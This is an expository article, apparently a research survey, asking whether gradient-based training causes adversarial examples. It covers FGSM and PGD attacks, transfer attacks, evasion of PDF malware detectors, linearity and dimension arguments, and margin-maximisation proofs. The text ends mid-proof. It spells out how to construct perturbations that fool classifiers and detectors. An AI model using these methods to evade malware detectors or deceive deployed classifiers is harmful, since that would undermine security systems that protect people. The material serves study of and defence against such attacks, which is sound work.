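# Does gradient-based training cause adversarial examples?

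## What adversarial examples are and what it means to blame the training method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-studied cases are pictures. A person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy, but an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) labels the original correctly and the copy wrongly, often with high confidence. Language models have a comparable weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) lists prompt injection, the use of crafted text to make a model misbehave, among the attacks on generative systems.

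Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an input can make a deep neural network misclassify it, but they still disagree about why. One possible cause is the training method. Engineers train nearly all neural networks by some form of gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the network's weights (its internal numbers), each in the direction that lowers the error on the training data fastest. Other possible causes are the nearly linear design of most networks, the random weights from which training starts, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and the data.

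### Measuring a small change

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a panda photograph from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, correctly labelled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the altered image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

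Here x is the original input, written as a list of numbers, and x + δ is the altered input. The two most common measures of the size of δ are ℓ∞, the biggest change to any single value, and ℓ2, the straight-line distance between the two inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. These measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. For example, images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.25 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.25 and an ℓ2 size of 0.25 × √784 = 7. Turning one pixel from white to black gives a size of 1 on both measures, so it is the larger change under ℓ∞ but much smaller under ℓ2. A claim that a model resists perturbations "of size ε" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure ε refers to.

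Calling an ε small requires judging that changes of that size leave the correct label the same. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed an ε of 0.25 on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank, and people can easily read the altered digits. The same ε would badly degrade many photographs.

The robust radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation of a stated size. Both are hard to compute exactly, so researchers estimate them by attacking the model. A successful attack with a perturbation of size 0.3 proves that the robust radius is at most 0.3, but a failed attack proves very little. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that nobody can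 be certain an attack has found the worst case. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound, which stronger attacks can only lower.

### The findings of 2013

Research on fooling classifiers is older than deep learning. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces it to 2004 and to early demonstrations that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear spam filter, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. It was not yet clear whether more flexible classifiers would be harder to fool.

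In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first released in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often certain keywords occur in a file. Removing an embedded object tends to break a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. The file stayed malicious throughout, so its correct label did not change. Adding five to ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a straight boundary as far as possible from both classes. Versions with a curved boundary took somewhat more keywords to evade, but they failed too. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes this as the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable to attack after training.

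In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make a network give a picture a chosen wrong label, and they found a hard-to-see change for every network and every picture they tried. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, classified a whole set of altered photographs as ostriches. Random noise is much less effective. On MNIST, a network still classified 51% of digits correctly when random noise made them barely readable, while chosen perturbations about one sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

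The definition has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural input altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong output.

### One chain rule, two gradients

Training starts from random weights, which researchers collect under the single symbol θ, and repeats one step many times, which Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, writes as

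θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁)

Here L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training data; η is the step size; and ∇L is the parameter gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. The attacks of 2013 instead used the input gradient, which measures how the loss or the output changes when the input changes and the weights stay fixed.

A small network shows how close the two are. Suppose that hidden unit k forms the sum hₖ = Σᵢ vₖᵢxᵢ + bₖ and passes on aₖ = σ(hₖ), where σ is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is g = σ(Σₖ wₖaₖ + b). By the chain rule, the sensitivity of the output to the sum in hidden unit k is

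sₖ = g(1 − g) · wₖ · aₖ(1 − aₖ)

One more application of the rule gives either gradient:

- for a weight, ∂g/∂vₖᵢ = sₖ · xᵢ
- for an input value, ∂g/∂xᵢ = Σₖ sₖ · vₖᵢ

Multiplying each by ∂L/∂g turns it into a derivative of the loss. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a network, works out sensitivities like sₖ layer by layer from the output backwards. Training only needs the gradients for the weights, but an attacker can extend the same calculation to the pixels with almost no extra computation. The formula for the input gradient contains the finished weights but doesn't depend on how they were found. A network whose weights came from a gradient-free search would also have an input gradient that an attacker could follow.

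Two attacks built on the input gradient recur throughout the literature. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every input value by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

where y is the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one pulls the point back to the nearest permitted perturbation, an operation written Π:

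xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Biggio and colleagues had already alternated steps and projections in this way. FGSM is exact only if the loss is linear over the whole step, so PGD is the stronger test. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that an attack that uses only gradients will rarely do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

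An attacker may not need the target's gradient, because perturbations made for one model often fool another. This is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. They made perturbations against one network and scaled them up to an average change of 0.1 per pixel. These caused an error rate of 98% in a differently shaped network trained on the same half and 43% in a network trained on the other half, while random noise of the same strength caused under 3%. At their original, smaller size, the perturbations fooled the network from the other half only 5.9% of the time. Biggio and colleagues trained a stand-in model on 100 files labelled by their target. Attacks made against the stand-in evaded the target almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of it.

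### What "the training method" covers

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected training early on, writing that adversarial examples seem to expose "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". But a fault in any part of a training run would fit that description: the optimiser, which is the rule that moves the weights; the objective, which is the quantity the optimiser lowers; the architecture, which determines the functions the network can compute; the initial weights, which set the starting point; or the data, which define what counts as a good fit.

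The optimiser and the objective are the easiest to confuse, since people speak of "gradient descent" when they mean the whole recipe. The usual objective is the average loss on unaltered examples. Nothing in it rewards a large robust radius, as Goodfellow and colleagues observed, so a fragile network that fits the data is a complete success by the standard set for it. Mądry and colleagues write down the alternative: minimise over θ the average of the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause,

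min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. Gradient descent can pursue this objective as well, in the procedure called adversarial training. Any robustness gained by switching from one objective to the other is a gain with the optimiser held fixed.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples that cannot be blamed on the optimiser. Some of the models they attacked were classifiers with no hidden units, trained with a penalty on large weights. The objective for such a model is bowl-shaped and has a single best solution, so every optimiser that runs to completion produces the same classifier. An average change of 0.062 per pixel still reduced one of these classifiers to zero accuracy on its own training images. Adversarial examples can therefore arise even when the optimiser has only one solution to find, though gradient descent could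 still be a cause in deep networks, where many different solutions fit equally well.

Szegedy and colleagues trained the MNIST networks in those experiments with L-BFGS rather than plain gradient descent. L-BFGS uses successive gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The experiments therefore cast early doubt on the narrow claim that plain gradient descent is to blame, but not on the broader claim that gradient-based methods in general are.

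### Three claims and how to test them

Someone who says that gradient-based training causes adversarial examples may have any of these in mind:

1. The search claim: gradients make adversarial examples cheap to find.
2. The design claim: because networks have to be trainable by gradients, designers choose models that are easy to fool.
3. The selection claim: among the networks that fit the training data, gradient descent selects fragile ones.

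The search claim is plainly right for ordinary networks, but it concerns finding adversarial examples and doesn't explain why they exist. If a different training method produced the same weights, the input gradient would be the same and the attack just as easy. Depriving the attacker of a useful gradient without changing the model makes the attack harder, but it leaves every robust radius unchanged. Biggio and colleagues came across this by accident when their neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than their support vector machines. The networks' output was almost flat around most malicious files, so the descent stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, evasion of the same networks rose sharply. Later researchers call the general problem gradient masking, and it can mislead any study that changes the training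 method and then measures robustness with a gradient attack.

The design claim comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote, "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." On this view, the architecture makes models vulnerable, and it is chosen because gradient descent can train it. Changing the optimiser while keeping the architecture should therefore have little effect on robustness, and that result would not be evidence against the claim. A relevant test would use a more powerful optimiser and allow other architectures that it makes trainable. For the claim to hold, some of those architectures must combine good accuracy with larger robust radii, and gradient descent must fail to train them where the new optimiser succeeds. If the resistant architectures were inaccurate under every optimiser, the need for gradients would not explain why they go unused.

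Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and the optimiser ends at one of them. Its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, even though nothing explicitly directs it to them, is called its implicit bias. Vardi describes the simplest case, a linear classifier on two classes that a flat boundary can separate. Many boundaries separate them, and researchers have proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, approaches the one with the largest ℓ2 distance to the closest training points. That boundary is the most robust linear fit at those points, measured in ℓ2, which is the opposite of what the selection claim predicts. The guarantee does not extend to ℓ∞, where a different boundary may be best. For networks with hidden layers, the known results concern how confidently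 a network fits its training points relative to the size of its weights, and a network can do well on that measure even if its boundary is close to the data.

Here the test is to swap the optimiser while holding the architecture, objective, initial weights and data fixed, then compare robust radii among networks that fit equally well. This can show that gradient descent is at fault only if the architecture can represent a robust network that fits the data. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that resists small perturbations, but that this does not guarantee a training algorithm will find it. It is also hard to hold everything else fixed. Many alternatives to gradient descent work only on small networks, start from different weights, or stop at a worse fit, and each of those differences could change the robust radius by itself.

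## Models built to train easily are nearly linear

The design claim rests on a short calculation that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It shows that small changes to the inputs of even a plain weighted sum can change its output a lot if there are enough inputs. Most explanations at the time instead attributed adversarial examples to the strong non-linearity of deep networks.

### Small changes that add up

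Take a single unit that computes w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the output becomes w·x + w·η, and only the last term is under the attacker's control. With a limit of ε on the change to any one input, the best choice is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, η = ε · sign(w). Every term then pushes the output the same way, and

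w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and m is their average. Extra inputs don't make the perturbation any larger in ℓ∞, but they increase its effect in proportion to n.

An MNIST image has n = 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the chosen perturbation moves the output by 0.1 × 0.1 × 784 = 7.84. If the sign of each change is random instead, most of the terms cancel, and the typical shift is 0.1 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.28. The chosen perturbation therefore moves the output 28 times as far as a random one of the same size. This factor is √n, so it grows with the number of pixels. This explains much of why Szegedy and colleagues could ruin a network's accuracy with changes much fainter than the noise it tolerated.

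When the sign of w·x + b decides between two classes, the same reasoning gives the ℓ∞ robust radius exactly:

robust radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

In the MNIST example, ‖w‖₁ is 78.4, so a digit that produces an output of 5 is only about 0.064 away from the other class.

Goodfellow and colleagues began their argument with the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit file discards brightness differences below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should ignore them too. But a linear unit responds to every change in proportion to its weight, and hundreds of tiny responses can add up to outweigh everything a person sees in the picture. They compared this to "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking material.

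### Why engineers keep networks close to linear

Engineers deliberately build deep networks from parts that behave much like weighted sums. A ReLU outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. As long as a change to the picture doesn't switch any of these units from one linear piece to another, the network's class scores are exactly linear in the pixels. The LSTM, a unit for sequences such as text, is also built to behave very linearly. Designers who kept the older S-shaped units tuned them to stay near the middle of the S, where the curve is almost straight.

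Designers chose nearly linear units because they make gradient training work. For an S-shaped unit with output a, the chain rule contributes a factor a(1 − a), which never exceeds 1/4 and is close to zero when the output is near either end of its range. A gradient passed back through ten layers is multiplied by ten such factors, whose product is less than one in a million. Unless large weights compensate, the early layers hardly learn. A ReLU that is switched on contributes a factor of 1.

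The same factors determine how strongly a change in the pixels affects the output. A network that passes gradients back to its early layers without shrinking them much will also tend to pass small perturbations forward without shrinking them much. Goodfellow and colleagues described a "fundamental tension" between designing models that are easy to train and designing models that use non-linear effects to resist attack. They thought more powerful optimisation methods might eventually remove this tension by making it possible to train more non-linear models.

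### Attacks that assume a straight line

If networks are nearly linear, FGSM's straight-line assumption should be good enough to fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues found that it was, in tests on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Softmax regression, the simplest model below, computes one weighted sum per class and turns the sums into probabilities. The model in the last row uses a very different kind of unit.

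| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The ε for CIFAR-10 applies to preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so each value moved by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. A logistic regression model, for which FGSM is exact, had an error rate of 1.6% when telling 3s from 7s on unmodified images and 99% at ε = 0.25.

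The success of FGSM doesn't prove that the networks are linear. For stronger evidence, the researchers moved an image of a single digit along the FGSM direction by varying amounts and recorded the maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' analogy, in which adversarial examples are scattered through the input space like the rational numbers among the reals, everywhere but each at an isolated point. If a whole region is adversarial, an attacker only needs to find roughly the right direction.

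Broad regions would also help to explain transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that different networks trained on the same task end up resembling the linear classifier for that task, so the same perturbation works on all of them. They made adversarial examples against a maxout network and compared its mistakes on them with other models' mistakes. When both models were wrong, softmax regression chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and an RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The higher agreement with softmax regression, a linear model, fits the proposal. But 54.3% is well above the rate expected from guessing randomly among the wrong digits, so either the RBF network also behaves partly like a linear model, as they suggested, or some of the agreement comes from the digits themselves.

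### Units that resist, at a price

A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds strongly only when the input is close to a stored centre μ. In its simplest form, its output is exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), where β > 0. This output falls towards zero as the input moves away from μ in any direction, whereas a linear unit's output keeps rising as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

The shallow RBF network in the table still misclassified more than half of the perturbed digits, but its confidence on those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary test digits. Such low confidence would be very useful to a system that could decline to answer. On images of random noise, the maxout network gave some digit a probability above 50% in 98.35% of cases. Softmax regression did so in 59.8% of cases, and the RBF network never did.

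RBF units generalise badly, because a shifted or reshaped digit may be far from every stored centre. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore tried several models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, hoping to keep the resistance to perturbations and gain accuracy. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist perturbations had high training error when they trained it with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples). Of their experiments, this one bears most directly on whether the need for gradients keeps resistant models out of use, but they report it in one sentence, without figures.

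### Does dimension really make things worse?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the arithmetic. The perturbation's contribution w·η grows in proportion to n, but so does the ordinary output w·x if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio of the two, which determines whether the label flips, therefore stays constant as n grows.

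They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 51. They added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each to separate the two digits. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing errors on 99% of the test digits required an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

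Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of image for which a linear model has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The support vector machine learned weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. Its boundary therefore lies where the right half is mid-grey, and the formula for the robust radius gives 0.5 per pixel however many pixels there are. People would also say that an image crossing that boundary is changing class. So linear behaviour in many dimensions is not sufficient for adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had written.

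The best reply is from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They agree that the original arithmetic overstated the growth, because it held the weight size fixed. In practice, engineers give a unit with n inputs initial weights of typical size proportional to 1/√n, so that its output stays about the same size as n grows. Then ‖w‖₁ grows like n × 1/√n = √n. The perturbation's effect on the output also grows like √n while the ordinary output stays about the same size, so the ratio still gets worse, but more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues predicted. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √n growth holds for a wide range of ReLU networks with random initial weights, almost regardless of architecture.

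Their experiment on trained networks, which are what matter in practice, used a method similar to Tanay and Griffin's but had the opposite result. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same. The average size of the input gradient grew with the square root of the number of inputs, and vulnerability to PGD rose with it.

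The two experiments are compatible if the effect of image size depends on how well the weights follow the signal. The support vector machine's weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7 at both resolutions. With such weights, each extra pixel adds as much to the ordinary output as to the attack. Deep networks start from random weights, which theorists have since proved make them almost linear at small scales. With random weights, an extra pixel adds nothing to the ordinary output on average but still gives an attacker another input to use. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that input gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that the gap widened with image size. They suspected that a network partly reverts to its initial gradients away from the training points. When they trained with strong regularisation against PGD attacks, the effect of image size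 weakened and eventually disappeared.

This also helps answer Tanay and Griffin's objection that linear models suffer from a different and milder problem. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are visible and look roughly like a blend of a 3 and a 7, whereas the one that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon is invisible and looks like noise. Perturbations should be visible when a classifier's weights follow the signal and invisible when they largely don't.

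### Perturbations that leave the true label alone

The formula ε‖w‖₁ includes perturbations that change what the input is, as the half-black images show. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) exclude these perturbations in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. In their basic setting, the correct labels come from a linear rule with weights w⋆, and a model has learned weights ŵ. A perturbation δ counts as "consistent" only if w⋆·δ = 0, which means it leaves the true score unchanged.

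An attacker restricted in this way can't use the part of ŵ that points along w⋆. Only the remainder, ŵ⊥, is of any use. For ℓ2 perturbations, a consistent attack on an input x exists exactly when

ε‖ŵ⊥‖₂ ≥ |ŵ·x|

For ℓ∞, the minimum of ‖ŵ − νw⋆‖₁ over all numbers ν replaces the length of ŵ⊥. Without the restriction, this quantity would be ‖ŵ‖₁ and the condition would be the one from Goodfellow and colleagues. A model whose weights point exactly along w⋆ has no consistent adversarial examples, and the support vector machine on the half-black and half-white images is nearly such a model.

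Vilucchio and colleagues derive the exact probability that a consistent attack exists when ŵ is imperfectly aligned with w⋆, for inputs that follow a bell-shaped distribution with equal variation in all directions. Suppose the correlation between ŵ and w⋆ is 0.5 and the attacker may use an ℓ2 perturbation one tenth as long as a typical input. The probability is then about 22% with 10 input dimensions and 98% with 784. Raising the correlation to 0.99 reduces the probability at 784 dimensions to about 31%. But for any fixed correlation below 1, the probability approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

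They divide the misalignment into a part that a better learning procedure could remove and a part that no procedure can remove, because the training data do not determine the true weights. If the true weights can take any values in a continuous range, the second part never quite reaches zero while the number of examples is a fixed proportion of the number of inputs. More examples per input reduce the error from consistent attacks faster than they reduce the ordinary robust error. If the true weights are sparse or take only a few possible values, it may be possible to recover them exactly.

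So in this model, even the best possible learner would have adversarial examples, and replacing gradient descent would not remove them. The result depends on the assumptions that labels follow a linear rule and that the data vary equally in all directions, and real images meet neither. Vilucchio and colleagues found that the risk falls when most of the variation lies in a few directions. The risk is higher for a model whose misdirected weights lie where the data vary least, which fits Tanay and Griffin's explanation that boundaries tilt along such directions until they pass close to the data. Requiring w⋆·δ to be exactly zero also excludes perturbations that move the true score slightly without changing the label, so the probabilities are, if anything, too low.

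### Curvature and stronger attacks

Another objection is that PGD, a multi-step attack, beats the single-step FGSM, although the extra steps would gain nothing against a truly linear network. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) take this as a sign that local non-linearity is critical, and they note that researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

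PGD's advantage shows that the gradient changes direction within the permitted distance, but not that curvature is why adversarial examples exist. At the perturbation sizes in the table above, a single step already produced error rates between 87% and 99.9% on the conventional models, so further steps could add little.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how far the straight-line approximation goes. For any differentiable network, the first-order estimate of the damage from an ℓ∞ attack is

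increase in loss ≈ ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

which is the linear formula with the input gradient in place of the weights. They trained many convolutional networks of identical design on CIFAR-10 with different kinds and amounts of regularisation, and then attacked them with PGD. Vulnerability was almost a function of the average gradient size alone, whichever method had produced the network. A simple penalty on the input gradient during training also gave about as good a trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training on PGD examples did. If curvature had been doing most of the work, a defence that looks only at the slope should have done worse.

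Those attacks were small, however, at 0.5% of the pixel range. Salvatore and colleagues use the usual CIFAR-10 standard of 8/255, or about 3.1%. The slope may well account for most of the damage at the smaller size but much less at the larger one.

Direct measurements of decision boundaries support one half of the linear account but cast doubt on the other. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from individual CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. For an ordinarily trained network, about the first fifty perturbations were too small to notice. The boundary was usually also close in the directions between them. Adversarial examples therefore occupy broad, connected regions, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued.

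But when Paiton and colleagues measured curvature, they found that adversarially trained networks had flatter boundaries near the images, and that greater curvature was associated with greater vulnerability. If making a network more robust straightens its boundary, it is hard to argue that the boundary was too linear.

Small changes can still accumulate despite this finding, because accumulation depends on steepness. Every linear classifier has a perfectly flat boundary, but its fragility depends on |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, the output's distance from zero divided by how fast an attacker can change it. Researchers still confuse steepness with linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which describes a way to alter images so that models trained on them learn little of use, treats a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign that a network has become more linear. A steeper network would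 show the same drop even if it were no more linear.

### From fragile units to gradient training

For given weights, ε‖w‖₁ is the same however they were found. Blaming gradient training therefore also requires showing that the need for gradients led to the choice of units. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that steep, high-dimensional models are fragile.

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the RBF network's units generalise badly because they respond only near stored points. A better optimiser would not fix this, so the network is not evidence that optimisation failed. The quadratic units come closer because they have a high error on the training set, but a model too inflexible to fit the data would have one too. Only a test with a stronger optimiser could distinguish the two explanations.

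Simon-Gabriel and colleagues link trainability to adversarial vulnerability differently, through the size of the initial weights. Smaller initial weights would give smaller input gradients, but in a deep network they would also make the signal fade from layer to layer until training became impossible. However, they point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every classification decision unchanged. The overall scale of the weights therefore can't explain where the decision boundaries lie. The random directions of the weights matter more, and a gradient-free search that started from random weights would have those too.

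If the design claim is right, adversarial examples come from the family of models that gradient training favours, rather than from gradient descent itself. But the claim is about typical members of that family. Two networks with the same units and the same fit to the data can have very different ratios of |w·x + b| to ‖w‖₁, so robustness can still depend on which one the optimiser finds.

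## Gradient descent can choose fragile networks over robust ones

The most direct evidence for the selection claim comes from proofs that, on certain kinds of data, gradient training ends at a fragile network even though the same architecture can represent a much more robust one that fits the data just as well. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for networks with one hidden layer and training points nearly at right angles to each other. The proof combines an existing theorem about where training ends with a new argument that every possible endpoint has a decision boundary close to the data.

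### Where training ends

Their networks compute

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where hidden unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, an outgoing weight vⱼ and a bias bⱼ, a constant that the unit adds to its sum. The sign of N(x) is the predicted class, and the correct labels y are +1 and −1. Theorists call this a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights. Multiplying every weight and bias by a positive number α multiplies the output by α² but never changes its sign. A network that scales like this, with any fixed power of α, is called homogeneous.

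The standard loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = y·N(x) is positive when the network is right. This loss approaches zero as q grows but never reaches it. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training point correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so gradient flow makes the weights grow without limit. Their direction, meaning the proportions between them, still converges, and it alone determines the predicted classes.

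To describe the possible directions, Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, used this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and biases. The best solution is the network with the smallest weights that gives every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. It is also the network with the largest parameter margin. Lyu and Li considered homogeneous networks trained with the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss, e^(−q). They proved that if gradient flow makes the loss small enough to guarantee that every training point is on the correct side, the weights head towards a KKT point of this problem. Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction of the weights converges.

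KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions play the same role in a constrained problem as a zero slope does in an ordinary one. The slope is zero at the bottom of a valley but also at the top of a hill, and similarly a KKT point need not be the best solution, or even the best in its neighbourhood. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021), Vardi, Shamir and Srebro constructed a case where gradient flow ends at an inferior KKT point with a fixed positive probability over the random initial weights. A proof that gradient flow ends at fragile networks therefore has to cover all the KKT points that training might reach, not only the best solution.

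Lyu and Li also proved that, for gradient descent with finite steps, a smoothed version of the parameter margin never decreases once the network fits the data. This is plausible because, when the weights are large, the exponential in the loss makes the lowest-scoring training points contribute nearly all of it, so training mostly raises their scores.

This theorem does not cover distances between inputs, so a network with a hidden layer can have a large parameter margin and still have a decision boundary close to the data.

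### Two networks that fit the same points

Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training points in d dimensions. Point i is xᵢ = √d · eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first half of the points are labeled +1 and the second half are labeled −1. If d is 10,000, each input has one entry of 100 and 9,999 zeros, and any two inputs are about 141 apart, which leaves plenty of room for a robust boundary.

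The two networks below each have one hidden unit per training point, with outgoing weight vⱼ = yⱼ. Both classify every training point correctly, with a score of magnitude exactly 1.

| | Robust network | Small-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights of unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Sum in unit i when the input is xᵢ | 1 | 1 |
| Sum in every other unit | −1 | 0 |
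| ℓ2 change that can flip the label | at least √d/2 | 2√2 |
| The same for d = 10,000 | at least 50 | about 2.8 |

In the robust network, the bias of −1 keeps each unit off unless the input is near that unit's training point. Each unit's incoming weight vector has length 2/√d, or 0.02, so a perturbation of length r can change the unit's sum by at most 0.02r. If r is below 50, the unit that should be on stays on and the others stay off, so the label cannot change.

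The small-weight network has no biases, so every training point lies exactly at the threshold of every other unit, and any move from there towards xⱼ activates unit j. Suppose an attacker takes a point with the label +1 and adds 4/√d, or 0.04, to each of the 5,000 entries that correspond to negative points. This perturbation has length 0.04 × √5,000, or about 2.83. Each negative unit has an incoming weight of 0.01 at its own entry, so its weighted sum rises by only 0.0004, but together the 5,000 increases lower the output by 2, from +1 to −1. Half the perturbation is enough to reach the decision boundary. The altered input is still about 141 away from every negative training point.

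Small changes add up here as they do in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum. The robust network prevents this because its biases stop each small change from contributing.

A bias that does this makes it harder to keep the parameters small. Incoming weights multiply an input of length 100, so a weight vector of length 0.01 can produce a sum of 1. The bias is added directly, so shifting the sum by −1 takes a bias of −1. For d = 10,000, the squared weights and biases add up to 20,004 in the robust network and 10,001 in the small-weight one. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a constant and dividing its outgoing weight by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged. With the constants that minimize each network's total, the gap widens to about 20,004 versus 200.

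### Why every endpoint is fragile

The small-weight network is only an illustration. To prove the general result, Vardi and colleagues start from the KKT conditions, which determine the form of every hidden unit:

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ aᵢⱼyᵢxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ aᵢⱼyᵢ

The coefficients aᵢⱼ are never negative, and aᵢⱼ is zero if training point i does not activate unit j or has a score above the minimum of 1. So each unit's incoming weights are a combination of training points, and the same coefficients determine its bias.

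The robust network breaks this rule. Its unit j has incoming weights 2xⱼ/d, so the coefficient is 2/d. The rule would therefore require a bias of 2/d, which is 0.0002 in the example, but the network needs a bias of −1. Gradient flow therefore cannot converge to this network.

The attack direction is the signed sum of the training points, s = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. All the training points have length √d, and p is the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. If there are m points and mp is smaller than d, then wⱼ·s has the same sign as vⱼ for every unit that has any incoming weights. To see why, expand wⱼ·s. Each training point contributes its inner product with itself, which is d, and its inner products with the other points can cancel at most mp of that. The rest of the argument, for a training point with label +1, goes as follows:

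1. Under the theorem's conditions, every training point has a score of exactly 1.
2. Moving the input against s lowers the sum in every unit with a positive outgoing weight, so these units cannot raise the output.
3. The same move raises the sum in every unit with a negative outgoing weight. Some of these units may start out switched off, but the tie between weights and biases prevents their sums from being far below zero, so a short move switches them on.
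4. Moving a little further makes these units lower the output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.

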